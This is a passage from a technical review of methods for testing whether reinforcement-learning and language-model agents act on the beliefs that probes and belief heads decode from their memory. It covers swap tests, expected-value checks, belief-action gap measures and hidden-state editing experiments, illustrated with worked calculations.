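| T-Maze, length 50, with 30% random moves | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Mountain Hike | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Mountain Hike, unknown direction | 0.60 | 0.62 |

Lambrechts and colleagues added either one or four irrelevant variables, which drifted at random. The recurrent state generally lost information about these variables as it gained information about the relevant part of the belief. In the T-Maze, however, one of the five cells, the bistable recurrent cell, didn't lose information about the added variables. With four of them, it also never gained information about the relevant ones or reached a high return.

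These results are good evidence that learning from reward can produce belief-like memory, but they don't show that the policy uses it. The correlations include networks at different stages of training, and training could raise both quantities without one causing the other. In the T-Maze, an optimal policy also needs very little of the measured information. Of the 6.67 bits, one is the correct turn and 5.67 are the agent's position. The agent can see whether it is in the corridor or at the junction, so it only has to remember the turn to act optimally. It needs its position to predict discounted reward accurately, and according to the paper, predicting values generally takes a richer memory than acting optimally. A network with 5.67 bits could encode its exact position and nothing about the turn. Mutual information also can't show whether stated probabilities would be calibrated, because it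 doesn't involve a stated belief.

### Decoding objects and maps

Guo and colleagues trained detached heads to state where things are, and their results show why the baselines matter. In a room where objects always started in the same places, the loss for object locations was between 0.040 and 0.049 for every training method. In a room with random placement, it was between 0.48 and 0.50. They concluded that the memory probably held no information about the objects in either room, and that the head had memorised the fixed places. Shuffling labels between episodes would have exposed the memorisation, because most labels in the fixed room would have stayed the same.

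Their finding that the memory captures objects better when they affect later observations comes from two versions of a small room with two randomly placed objects. In the first, touching an object sent the agent back to its starting point, while in the second the objects had no effect. For the method that predicted up to 30 steps ahead from the agent's planned actions, the loss was 0.086 in the first version and 0.164 in the second. In the second version, the head located the objects only while they were in view, but in the first it still located them after the agent had turned away. When the agent had seen only one object, the head also lowered the probability of places where the agent had looked without finding the other.

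A further test placed the agent in one of two identical hallways. The reports were split between the two until the agent could see out of the end, then settled on the correct one. An exact posterior would behave this way, although Guo and colleagues judged the match by inspecting examples and didn't compute a divergence. The heads were also large, with two hidden layers of 512 units. Above all, the agents moved at random, so there was no trained policy to use the memory.

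*Shaping Belief States with Generative Environment Models for RL* decoded whole maps, again without letting the decoder affect the agent's training. In its main test, a hand-written controller moved through a city of randomly placed coloured blocks while a network learned to predict future first-person views. A decoder then drew a top-down map of the city. Buildings appeared on the map when they came into view and stayed there after they went out of view.

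The decoder's accuracy depended on what the network had learned to predict. A contrastive loss, which trains the network to tell real future views from others, gave the best estimates of position but poor maps. A model that generated the future views, combined with a compressed memory, gave the best maps. Its maps had a mean squared error of about 117 when it predicted up to 12 steps ahead, compared with about 160 for the contrastive loss with one-step predictions. Accurate estimates of the agent's position therefore don't guarantee that the memory holds the rest of the scene.

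The study also trained agents with reinforcement learning, and decoding a map from their memories was harder. Predicting further ahead improved the maps, but the agents didn't earn more reward. The paper suggests that fixed landmarks on the horizon were enough to guide the agents to the goal. If so, the agents didn't need the better maps in their memories, and testing the decoder alone could not have revealed this.

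## Comparing the reports with the agent's actions

Even an accurate report may come from information the agent ignores when it acts. Before editing the network, a researcher can try an easier test, which is to change what the agent sees or sort ordinary episodes and check whether the actions fit the reports.

### One episode with and without a swap

Rabinowitz and colleagues ran agents in new mazes until each one reached the subgoal, and kept the episodes in which the agent had already seen its preferred object. They then continued each episode in two versions, one where the objects swapped places and one where they stayed in place. The two versions are identical until the swap, so only the swap can explain a difference in the agent's reports or action probabilities.

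They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two distributions p and q with average m = (p + q)/2, it is

D(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence has a maximum of log 2, about 0.69 nats, which it reaches when two distributions have no possible outcome in common. Suppose the blue object appears next to the agent. If the report moves all its probability to the object's new square, which had none before, the report's divergence is 0.69. If the probability of stepping towards the object rises only from 0.05 to 0.15, and the other actions' probabilities keep the same proportions to each other, the policy's divergence is 0.014.

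A small divergence in the policy isn't necessarily a fault, because the best action often stays the same when the belief changes. Here is how a well-informed agent that prefers the blue object should respond:

| What happens at the subgoal | Report about the blue object | Next-step policy |
|---|---|---|
| The objects swap out of view | No change | No change |
| The blue object appears in view, in a different direction from its old square | Moves to the new square | Turns towards the new square |
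| The blue object appears in view, on the way to its old square | Moves to the new square | No change |
| The pink and green objects trade places in view, and the other two objects' squares are out of view | The probability of the old square falls to 0.5 | Depends on how far away the two remaining squares are |

The 0.5 in the last row follows from assuming that a swap makes all arrangements equally likely. The agent now knows that a swap happened, and the blue object is as likely to have traded places with the fourth object as to have stayed where it was.

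A fair comparison has to separate the swaps that change the best next action from those that don't. Rabinowitz and colleagues instead grouped swaps by their distance from the agent and averaged the changes in reports and policies separately. The two averages could look alike even if the reports changed in one half of the episodes and the policies in the other. Recording both changes for each episode would show whether this happened.

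They also measured how much time the agent would go on to spend at each square, giving less weight to later steps. After an unseen swap, the next action was the same as without a swap, but the later paths differed because the agents corrected course. An agent acting on a good belief would do the same, since it has no reason to change direction until it sees something unexpected.

### The hand-built Sally-Anne test

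For a cleaner case, Rabinowitz and colleagues built a path by hand. An agent with a 5 × 5 window sees its preferred blue object, and the researchers then force it to walk away to the subgoal, where a swap may or may not happen. If there is no swap, the best next action is to go left, back towards the blue object. Lengthening the path puts the object's original square out of view. The measure is the relative fall in the probability of going left:

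Δπ_L = [π(left | no swap) − π(left | swap)] / π(left | no swap) × 100%

For example, if the swap lowers this probability from 0.8 to 0.2, Δπ_L is 75%. The swap sharply lowered the probability of turning back when the original square was within two squares of the agent, but made no difference when it was farther away. In those cases, the agent was just as likely to head back for an object that was gone.

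At short distances, an agent could pass this test without memory, because it can see whether the blue object is still there. At long distances, the score must be zero because the agent's inputs don't change. A high probability of going left when the blue object is out of view would indicate memory, but Δπ_L doesn't show that probability. An agent that had forgotten the object and went left with probability 0.2 in both versions would also score zero.

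### The report changes before the policy does

In one of the paper's example mazes, an agent with a 5 × 5 window reaches the subgoal and the blue object appears above it. The belief head's report changes immediately, but the probability of moving up rises only a little. One step later the policy changes sharply, and from then on the agent almost always goes straight to the object.

Rabinowitz and colleagues don't comment on this mismatch. We can see it only by comparing their figures for the reports and the policy and reading the appendix. There, they note that agents with larger windows were often slow to respond to swaps, whereas agents with a 3 × 3 window reacted more strongly to a swap right next to them. They suggest that an agent with a large window can step away and still see the object, but an agent with a small window may lose sight of it. They didn't test this explanation.

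The training losses suggest another reason. Stepping away from the object and back takes two moves and lowers the reward by 0.01. A report that still gave the object's new square a probability of 0.025 would add 3.69 nats to the belief loss on that step. Rewards and losses aren't in the same units, but training pushes the head harder than the policy to respond at once.

The delay could arise because the head reads a fresh trace of the observation while the policy reads a memory that changes one step later. It could also arise if both read the same record and the policy has learned to respond slowly to it, so the delay alone doesn't show that they read different records. Either way, a comparison would find disagreement at the moment of the swap and agreement one step later, so it is worth comparing reports and actions over several steps.

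### Whether the action fits the reported probabilities

A stricter test is whether the agent's action has the highest expected value under its reported belief. Suppose the reported belief is that the object is at a site 8 steps away with probability 0.6 and at a site 3 steps away with probability 0.4. Finding the object is worth 1, and the episode ends when the agent reaches either site. The expected value of going to a site is then the probability that the object is there minus the penalty for walking there.

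| Cost per step | Far site | Near site | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.6 − 8 × 0.005 = 0.56 | 0.4 − 3 × 0.005 = 0.385 | Far |
| 0.05 | 0.6 − 8 × 0.05 = 0.20 | 0.4 − 3 × 0.05 = 0.25 | Near |

Going to the near site conflicts with the agent's report if the step penalty is below 0.04, but fits the report if the penalty is above 0.04. So to run the test, we need to know the agent's preferences as well as its belief. The reward function used in training is a natural first guess at those preferences, but a trained agent may act as if the step penalty were larger or smaller than it was in training.

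The best first stop also depends on whether the agent can check both sites. Suppose it can check one and then walk to the other, 11 steps away. Starting with the near site takes 3 + 0.6 × 11 = 9.6 steps on average, and starting with the far site takes 8 + 0.4 × 11 = 12.4. The near site is now the better first stop whatever the penalty per step, even though the object is less likely to be there. Sighted agents in the 2018 mazes can search like this because they see an object before they step on it. Checking whether they walk to the most probable square would therefore count some sensible searches as conflicts between their reports and their actions.

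Even with known preferences, a choice reveals little about the exact probability behind it. If the agent can visit only one of the two sites, it should choose the far one when its probability exceeds

0.5 + c × (d_far − d_near) / 2

where c is the cost per step and the d's are the distances. At the 2018 cost of 0.005, a difference of 20 steps raises this threshold only to 0.55. An agent that acted on a probability of 0.6 would make the same choice as one that acted on 0.925.

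With higher costs, we could run the calculation in reverse by varying the distances and finding the reported probability at which the agent switches sites. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) similarly uses language models' choices to infer the probability at which they switch. It finds that the models' stated probabilities are a useful directional measure of belief, but the models don't necessarily choose by applying the stated decision rule to the stated probability.

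In the mazes, it may be more revealing to look at cases where the exact posterior and a simple rule lead to different actions. Suppose an agent that prefers the green object finds the pink one on the blue object's old square. If all arrangements are equally likely after a swap, the green object is equally likely to be on any of three squares, so the agent should usually try the nearest one first. An agent that always returns to the last sighting would go to the green object's old square, however far away it is. If the head reports three equal probabilities but the agent keeps walking past nearer candidates, the policy is probably using a cruder record than the head.

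### Inferring the preferences from behaviour

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, estimate the preferences instead of assuming them. They had a language model, gpt-oss-20b, navigate a text version of a 9 × 9 grid with a key and a locked door. They used probes on the model's activations to estimate a belief about the state. To infer preferences, they applied a form of inverse reinforcement learning, fitting a value g to each state so that the model's actual moves would be as probable as possible for an agent that favours higher-valued states.

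They then define the belief-action gap as the expected value that the chosen action a loses compared with the best action under the decoded belief:

R = max_a′ E[g(state after a′)] − E[g(state after a)]

The gap is separate from what the agent loses by not knowing the state. In the two-site example with a penalty of 0.005, an agent that visits the near site has a gap of 0.56 − 0.385 = 0.175. If it had known where the object was, it could have expected 0.6 × 0.96 + 0.4 × 0.985 = 0.97. The remaining 0.97 − 0.56 = 0.41 of its expected loss comes from uncertainty and doesn't count against its consistency.

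Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to choose a move immediately and 0.268 after it reasoned in writing. The decoded belief became less precise (its entropy rose from 1.49 to 2.09), so a more precise estimate of the state doesn't explain the smaller gap.

These numbers depend heavily on the estimated beliefs and preferences. The model receives the whole grid at every step, so the exact posterior is always certain, and the uncertainty in the decoded belief may come mostly from the probe. The inferred preferences predicted only 29.2% of the model's moves in unfamiliar states before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. Okcu and colleagues also fitted the preferences separately for the two conditions, so part of the drop in the gap may come from measuring it against different preferences.

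When Okcu and colleagues asked about the squares around the agent, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked one direction, but it still chose to move that way. They also recorded 682 changes in the model's preferred move during its written reasoning. At least one of six reports about the current state switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases.

### A test that needs no preferences

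*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) uses a test that doesn't require knowing the agent's preferences. If an agent acts only on its reported belief, then among occasions with the same report, its action should give no further information about the truth.

For example, suppose the report gives the far site a probability of 0.6 on 100 occasions, and the object is there on 60 of them. The agent goes to the far site 50 times and finds the object there 40 times. It goes to the near site the other 50 times, and the object is at the far site on only 20 of those occasions. The report is calibrated, but the agent's choice predicts the location better than the report does. Preferences can't explain this because they contain no information about where the object is, so the policy must be using information that the report leaves out.

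For a belief head, however, passing this test means little. The policy acts on the hidden state h, so once we know h, the action a tells us nothing more about the location s. If the head reports exactly p(s | h), then over all occasions with the same report b and the same action,

p(s | b, a) = Σ_h p(h | b, a) p(s | h) = b(s)

A perfectly trained head therefore always passes, even if the policy ignores the objects and walks left every time. A failure is more informative because it shows that the policy uses information about the location that the head has missed.

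### Evidence from language-model agents

Several studies from 2026 compare beliefs and actions in language-model agents on a larger scale. Unlike a recurrent maze agent, most of these agents can reread a written record of what they have observed, so their mistakes needn't come from forgetting. The "reports" in these studies include probe outputs, answers to questions and sentences written before each move.

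Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, tested three models on a 5 × 5 grid. The agent sees only the four neighbouring squares, but its prompt lists every square it has discovered. The researchers trained a linear probe on the model's activations to predict how far from the goal each possible move would leave the agent. They calculated the correct distances on the map known so far, treating undiscovered squares as free, so the test didn't penalise the agent for obstacles it hadn't seen.

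The probe ranked the best move first but the policy chose a worse one in 34.2–58.3% of states, depending on the model. The reverse happened in 0.1–1.8%. In a simulated web shop, where the researchers estimated the value of clicking on a product from 40 sampled continuations, the corresponding figures were 39.8–43.9% and 8.3–12.7%.

The probe learned from the correct distances and was right on about 98% of states or more, so there were few states where it could be wrong and the policy right. This makes the imbalance on the grid less surprising. The probe may also have done part of the calculation itself. But it ranked moves well even when a known obstacle forced a detour, where the distance ignoring obstacles is misleading, so the activations held more than the direction of the goal. Many of the failures are also hard to explain by missing information, because in 32.5–81.2% of grid runs the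 agent at some point repeated the same pair of actions, such as stepping back and forth between two squares.

Sin and colleagues studied agents that list the possible answers before each move. When the list named a single answer and the agent committed to an answer on that turn, it gave the listed one at least 96% of the time. But the untrained models also acted against their lists. As described earlier, when the evidence was insufficient and several answers were still listed, they answered anyway on 3–68% of turns. After training with a reward for gathering evidence until it was sufficient, they did so on 0.1–2.2%.

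The lists did not become consistently more accurate across all turns, although the trained agents were less likely to settle on a single answer too early. The reward did not depend on the lists. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from agents acting on what they had written rather than from better beliefs.

Whether an early answer conflicts with the stated belief again depends on the agent's preferences. If the object could be under either of two cups, answering now is right half the time, while lifting one more cup shows where it is. Guessing would make sense only if an extra step reduced the value of a correct answer by more than half. In the training reward for the cup task, an extra step multiplies that value by about 0.82, so lifting the cup is clearly better. The models were also instructed to answer only once the evidence identified the answer.

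The agreement of 96% or more doesn't show that the written list caused the action. These models write out their reasoning first, then the list, then the action. The action may follow from the list, or both may follow from the reasoning.

An agent's belief and action can also agree while both are out of date. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) studied language-model agents in a text-based household. In one example, the agent sees a knife on a table but keeps searching for one. The researchers collected 100 such cases and measured the agent's belief by adding a yes-or-no question to its history. They took the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no", then subtracted the same difference for the question without any history, to remove any bias towards one answer.

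Before the action that led to the missed observation, the agents leaned towards neither answer. After the action, but before its result arrived, they leaned strongly towards the wrong one. The result then moved the score only slightly towards the right answer, and the belief stayed wrong. Wang and colleagues call this belief inertia. In 95% of the cases it persisted even when they cut the history to the last two turns, so the length of the history was not the main problem.

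In a separate check on 100 cases, the answers matched the agent's next written thought 96% of the time when the thought implied "no" and 92% when it implied "yes". This is good evidence that the questions measure something related to the agent's reasoning. The agreement in the main study is weaker evidence because the researchers selected cases in which the reasoning ignored the observation.

Adding a true description of the household to the agents' histories made the measured belief correct, and the agents completed more tasks. The network stayed the same, but the description was a new input to everything it computed, so the description could have improved the actions without going through whatever the yes-or-no question measures.

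### Why behaviour alone can't settle the question

Reports and actions may agree because they share a common cause. If the head and the policy read separate records of the same sightings, the agent can still pass the paired swap test, the Sally-Anne test and the expected-value test, however many episodes we run.

An agent's reports and actions can disagree because the agent controls its movement poorly. The 2018 agents choose their actions at random from the policy's probabilities, and their training rewards some variety. An agent that takes the best action 90% of the time makes at least one other move in about 65% of ten-step walks. Judging the agent by its destination instead of its individual steps removes some of this noise, but not the effect of a badly learned route. An agent could use its memory of the blue object at every step and still get stuck behind a wall.

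## Editing the hidden state to see whether the action follows

Suppose again that an agent keeps two records of the same sighting, now as two numbers, h = (m, r). It sets both to 1 if it sees the blue object on the right and to −1 if it sees it on the left. Once the object is out of view, the policy moves the agent right if m is positive and left if m is negative. The belief head's output depends only on r. It reports the probability that the object is on the right as 1/(1 + e^(−3r)), which is 0.95 when r is 1 and 0.05 when r is −1.

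On ordinary runs m and r are always equal, so the report and the action come apart only if we change the numbers by hand:

| Memory (m, r) | Reported probability of "right" | Action |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), unedited | 0.95 | Right |
| (1, −1) | 0.05 | Right |
| (−1, 1) | 0.95 | Left |
| (−1, −1) | 0.05 | Left |

Another agent might use m for both the policy and the head. It would behave identically on every ordinary run, but changing m would change both its report and its action.

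### The procedure

A real hidden state has hundreds or thousands of unlabelled numbers, so the researcher has to use the head to find out which ones to change:

1. Run the agent until the object is out of view and the best next move depends on where it is. Save the maze and the hidden state.
2. Choose a target belief and write down what the agent should do if it acts on that belief.
3. Change h_t until the head reports the target belief.
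4. Continue the episode from the edited state and, separately, from the unedited one, with the same random numbers.
5. Count the edit as a success only if the agent makes the predicted change.
6. Repeat with random changes of the same size, and compare the success rates.

The target belief has to differ from what the agent already believes and call for a different action. When Doering and colleagues edited the beliefs in their pedestrian observer, they marked the destination as closed and similar places as open. The observer usually believed already that the similar places were open, so nearly all the information came from marking the destination as closed.

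If the head is linear, its scores are z = Wh, with one row of weights w_s for each location s. To move the reported belief from square A to square B, we need to raise z_B − z_A by some amount δ. The smallest change that does this is

Δh = δ (w_B − w_A) / ‖w_B − w_A‖²

Suppose the head gives 0.925 to A and 0.025 to B, and we want to swap these probabilities. The difference z_B − z_A is log(0.025/0.925) = −3.61 and has to become 3.61, so δ is 7.22. The edit also shifts the score of any other square whose weight vector is not orthogonal to w_B − w_A, so we should check the whole report afterwards.

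Another way is to copy the relevant component from a donor run in which the agent saw the object at B. If u is the readout direction w_B − w_A scaled to length 1, the edited state is

h′ = h + u [u · (h_donor − h)]

This changes only the state's component along u. The new component is a value that the network itself produced, whereas an edit with a hand-picked δ may push the state further along u than it ever goes in normal use.

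An LSTM needs extra care because it carries two sets of numbers, a cell state and an output. The policy and the head take the output, which the network recomputes from the cell state at every step. If we edit only the output, the old location stays in the cell state and can return one step later. We should therefore edit the cell state and recompute the output from it.

### Editing through a nonlinear head

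The 2018 belief head is nonlinear, so no single direction in the memory stands for "the blue object is at B". We can instead search for an edit by gradient descent. This uses the same machinery as training, but the weights stay fixed and the hidden state changes. Starting from the agent's actual state h_t, we lower

J(h) = −Σ_s b*(s) log b(s | h) + μ ‖h − h_t‖²

where b* is the target belief, b(s | h) is the head's report and μ sets how strongly we penalise large edits. Each step moves h a little way against the gradient of J, and we stop when the report is close to b*. To keep the reports about the other four objects where they were, we add a similar term for each of them with its current report as the target.

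The search can get stuck, because a ReLU unit with a negative input passes back no gradient. Starting from a donor state, or partway towards one, usually avoids this. The edit will probably spread over several squares of the memory grid. If each of the head's three layers combines a 3 × 3 patch, the score for one square depends on a 7 × 7 patch of the memory.

A successful search for an edit guarantees only that the report has changed. Many different edits can usually change it, and some may leave the record that the policy uses unchanged, so the choice of edit direction can itself lead to a wrong conclusion.

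### Equal-size controls

With five possible actions, a large edit will sometimes change the action to the predicted one by luck. Edits of the same size in random directions show how often this happens, and without them a success rate of 30% can't be interpreted.

Random edits are a fairly lenient control, however. In d dimensions, the average overlap (the absolute cosine) between a random direction and any fixed one is about √(2/(πd)), which is 0.07 for 128 dimensions. A random edit therefore moves the head's scores only about 7% as far as an equal-size edit along the readout direction. It also mostly misses the other directions the network uses, so beating it shows that the edited direction matters for something, but not necessarily for the object's location.

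A stricter control edits the record of a different object through the same head. If the agent changes course when we move the blue object's reported location, but not when we move the pink object's by the same distance, general disruption is unlikely to explain the change. We can also use the difference between two ordinary hidden states as a control direction, scaled to the size of the original edit, because the network often undergoes changes of that kind.

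### Copying the whole hidden state

Replacing the entire hidden state with one from a donor run, in which the blue object was at B, doesn't test whether the policy and the head use the same information. The policy's output depends only on the hidden state and the current observation. If the current observation is the same in both runs, the swap must therefore produce the donor run's action probabilities, along with its report. This holds for every recurrent agent, including the one with memory (m, r). The policy and the head share nothing in that agent, yet copying (−1, −1) into a run with (1, 1) changes both the report and the action.

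Whole-state copying is still useful as an upper limit on the effect of smaller edits. If replacing the agent's entire memory doesn't change its destination, then its memory of the object doesn't determine where it goes, and we don't need a separate explanation for why a smaller edit has no effect.

### How an edit can fade

The agent keeps observing after an edit. If the head now reports the blue object at B and the agent arrives to find B empty, a well-functioning network should drop the edited belief, and the agent should turn around. The researcher should therefore score where the agent goes first, not which object it eventually consumes. Evidence can also weaken an edit gradually. In Doering and colleagues' observer, marking the destination as closed lowered its predicted probability by about 0.02 after a quarter of the path. Doering and colleagues think such effects shrink as the observer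 sees more of the path.

The network's own dynamics can undo an edit too. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, trained agents on mazes and video games and let each one repeat the same task many times without clearing its memory. The hidden states settled into a closed loop. When the researchers perturbed a hidden state, it left the loop briefly and then returned. They measured this by running a perturbed copy beside the original and averaging the logarithm of the ratio between successive distances,

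λ = average of log(distance at step k + 1 / distance at step k)

The average was mostly below zero in trained networks, so the perturbations shrank, and above zero in untrained ones. With λ = −0.05, for example, a perturbation would shrink by half after 14 steps.

In that experiment the agents received much the same observations in every round, which may have helped to restore the original state. Observations can't restore the memory of an object that is out of view. If an agent remembers for 20 steps whether the object was at A or at B, its hidden state has to differ between the two cases for all 20 steps. An edit that properly changes the memory from A to B should last about as long. If the report goes back to A after two steps with nothing new in view, the edit probably changed only part of the memory or missed it.

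Recording the report at every step will show whether the edit lasts. Reapplying the edit at every step keeps the report at B, and the result can show that the policy responds to the record, but not that the agent's memory would have maintained it without the repeated edits.

### Redirecting a Sokoban agent

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) edited the memory of an agent trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a walled 8 × 8 grid and can't pull them. The agent has three layers of convolutional LSTM, the kind of memory that the 2018 agents use, and updates them all three times before each move. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board.

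The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each probe outputs up, down, left, right or never. It reads only the 32 numbers at that square, so it has 160 weights. Probes that read a 3 × 3 patch did hardly better, which suggests that the network stores its plans for a square at that square.

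To change the plan at a square, Bush and colleagues added the probe's weight vector for the desired answer to that square's 32 cell-state numbers. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the unedited agent takes the short one. At every step, they added the vector for "never" along the short route. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent made that move. In 200 levels, the edits were meant to make the agent take the long route itself, and in another 200, to make it push a box along the long route. They made each set of 200 by rotating and reflecting 25 designs.

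An edit succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the longer route. This is a demanding criterion, because an agent that the edit had merely confused would be unlikely to finish the puzzle. The table shows the success rates for the trained probes' vectors and for random vectors of similar size, averaged over five probes of each kind:

| Edited layer | Agent's path: trained | Agent's path: random | Box's path: trained | Box's path: random |
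|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often. For the agent's path, their success rates had a standard deviation of 33 to 38 percentage points, so some random vectors must have redirected the agent most of the time and others almost never. Perhaps any strong disturbance along the short route can divert the agent, in which case part of the trained probes' success may come from where the researchers made the edit rather than what it encoded. The box result in layer 3, where random vectors almost always failed, is the clearest evidence that the content matters.

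In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the plan decoded four steps later had also switched to the long route. The decoded plan and the behaviour changed together, as we would expect if the agent uses what the probe reads.

But this content is a plan, not a belief about something unseen. The agent sees the whole board at every step, so it never has to remember where a box is. The probes' labels also came from what the agent later did, so the probes were likely to find information connected to its choice of actions. A belief head, by contrast, learns from the locations of objects, including objects the agent has no reason to approach.

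### Hidden automata

Allchin's experiments are closer to a test of memory, because the agent can't see the state it has to track. Each task is a finite automaton, which has a set of states, a rule δ for moving between them and some accepting states. In every task, including the divisibility tasks described earlier, the agent picks about half of the symbols and the environment draws the rest at random. The agent sees the symbols and the time remaining, and it earns a reward of 1 if the last state is an accepting one.

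The known rules give the best possible chance of success from any state q with n steps left:

V(q, n) = ½ max_a V(δ(q, a), n − 1) + ½ average_a V(δ(q, a), n − 1)

with V(q, 0) equal to 1 for accepting states and 0 for the others. They also determine which symbol the agent should choose in each state, so it is clear what an edit should do. Take the task in which a binary number has to be divisible by 3. Appending the digit d to a number with remainder q gives the remainder of 2q + d. If the agent chooses the last digit, it should choose 0 when the remainder is 0, and 1 when the remainder is 1. Editing the memory from "remainder 0" to "remainder 1" should therefore change the choice from 0 to 1. A remainder of 2 loses whatever the agent does, so an edit to that state predicts nothing at the last step.

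The agent's memory is a GRU, a recurrent network similar to an LSTM but simpler, with a hidden state of 128 numbers. When Allchin trained the same kind of network directly on the correct states, it tracked them perfectly, even on sequences four times as long as those in training. So if an agent trained by reinforcement learning fails to encode the state, the cause is its training, not a lack of capacity.

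Agents trained on reward alone often failed to learn the state. Allchin trained agents on 153 randomly generated automata and compared a linear probe with always guessing the most common state, scoring the probe by the fraction of the possible improvement it achieved. In 103 of the automata, no symbol ever merges two states, so the agent can never safely forget the past. The probe achieved less than half of the possible improvement in 86 of these, and in 20 of the other 50. One likely reason is that later random symbols hide the effect of an early choice. If the goal is an even number of 1s, a single random digit later makes even and odd equally likely, so the earlier choice doesn't change the chance of reward.

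The full set of divisibility tasks fills in the earlier comparison between k = 3 and k = 11:

| k | Success with reward alone, relative to the best possible | Gain from the auxiliary loss | Probe's margin with reward alone, as a share of its margin with the auxiliary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.97 | −0.01 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| 7 | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
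| 9 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 11 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.31 |

More informative observations can provide much of the same benefit as an auxiliary loss. For k = 5, Allchin added an extra symbol at each step that revealed the state 10% of the time and was otherwise noise. Success reached 0.90 without any auxiliary loss, and 0.93 when the agent also had to predict the extra symbol.

To test whether the agents used the state, Allchin changed the hidden activations along the probe's direction and checked whether the agent's preferred symbol changed to the one the new state called for. In seven agents trained with an auxiliary loss, this happened in 0.32 to 0.68 of cases, depending on the agent, compared with 0.00 to 0.21 for changes of equal size in random directions. The random controls are especially important because most of the tasks have only two symbols, so an agent that changes its choice for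 any reason can only switch to the other one.

Results were mixed for agents trained on reward alone to make the sequence end in 101. The state was easy to decode even though the agents played far from optimally. Across five training runs, edits produced the predicted symbol in 4% to 47% of cases, compared with 4% to 7% for random directions. Edits did better than random in three runs and no better in the other two. The same network, task and training method can therefore produce one agent that uses the decoded state and another that apparently doesn't, so testing only one agent would have been misleading about the others.

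The comparison doesn't establish that the auxiliary loss makes an agent use what it encodes, because in this test Allchin didn't compare agents with and without the loss on the same tasks. A loss that improves an agent's memory of something it needs also gives the policy a better record to learn from.

Because the symbols determine the state exactly, the edits test only whether an agent uses a remembered fact, such as a remainder of 1. They can't test whether it would act differently on a probability of 0.6 than on one of 0.9.

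### Directions that a network can do without

Removing what a probe reads has little effect on other recurrent networks. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) studied a network with 27 million weights that solves Sudoku puzzles and 30 × 30 mazes by revising its answer up to 16 times. It has two hidden states and updates the low-level one more often than the high-level one.

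Linear probes on the final high-level state could tell with about 88% accuracy whether a Sudoku digit repeated another in its row, column or box. In the mazes, they could tell with 96% accuracy whether the network's answer contained a valid path. The researchers then removed each probe's direction ŵ (scaled to length 1) from the hidden state z:

z ← z − (z · ŵ) ŵ

The network's answers barely changed, and removing random directions had about the same effect.

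Intervening on a whole hidden state had much larger effects. Replacing the high-level state with one from another Sudoku puzzle lowered the share of correct cells by 61 percentage points at step 4 and by 67 at the last step, and the answer shifted towards the other puzzle's digits. In the mazes, replacing the low-level state cut the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points from step 4 onwards, whereas replacing the high-level state did little until the last step. Probes could decode the validity of the path almost equally well from both states, so their accuracy did not indicate which state affected the path at which step.

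Rodrigues and Kang also used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Removing the 50 most active features lowered Sudoku accuracy by about 3.6 points, compared with about 3.4 for 50 random ones. They conclude that the information the network depends on is spread widely over its hidden state.

This is a good reason not to infer use from decoding, but it doesn't contradict the results of Bush and colleagues or Allchin. Rodrigues and Kang removed a direction rather than setting it to a new value, and removal can miss information that a network stores more than once. Suppose the policy in the two-number example depends on the sign of m + r. Setting r to 0 leaves the sum positive, so the agent still goes right even though it uses r. Setting r to −2 would make the sum negative and send the agent left.

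The network may also not need the decoded variables. It could correct a Sudoku digit without using a summary of whether the row contains a repeat. These networks learned from correct solutions to fully visible puzzles, so they never had to retain information that had gone out of view. Of the three studies, Allchin's is the most relevant to the 2018 agents, which also have to retain such information and very probably had an auxiliary loss.

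### The missing test on the 2018 agents

The mazes used by Rabinowitz and colleagues suit such a test well, though they never edited a hidden state. The test needs two versions of a maze that differ only in whether the blue object is at square A or square B, with the other square empty. The researcher forces an agent that prefers blue along a path from which it sees both squares, and then onto a subgoal halfway between them. If A and B are each three squares from the subgoal, an agent with a 5 × 5 window can see neither when it arrives. Its observation is then the same in both versions, so it must rely on memory to choose the direction of the blue object.

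The edit should come just after the agent consumes the subgoal, because until then the agent should head for the subgoal wherever the blue object is. Swaps should be off during the test. The agent can't tell, so its belief should still allow for one. In the version with the blue object at A, the researcher then continues the episode in four ways:

- with the memory unchanged
- with the whole memory copied from the version with the object at B
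- with a gradient edit that makes the head report B
- with a random edit of the same size

Rabinowitz and colleagues ran 200 random continuations to estimate where an agent would spend its time. The same number here would give the share of continuations in which the agent goes to B first, with a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points. Whole-state copying sets the upper limit, so a natural score is

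share of the possible effect = (P_edit − P_none) / (P_copy − P_none)

where each P is the probability of going to B first. If the agent goes to B in 5% of unedited continuations, 90% after a full copy and 73% after the gradient edit, the score is 0.68/0.85 = 0.8. If random edits send it to B 8% of the time, they score 0.04.

The researcher can also vary the target belief, setting the probability of B from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.2. The two squares are equally far away, so an agent that acts on these probabilities should switch at about 0.5. If it switches only when the report passes 0.9, the policy probably uses some of what the head reads but weighs it differently.

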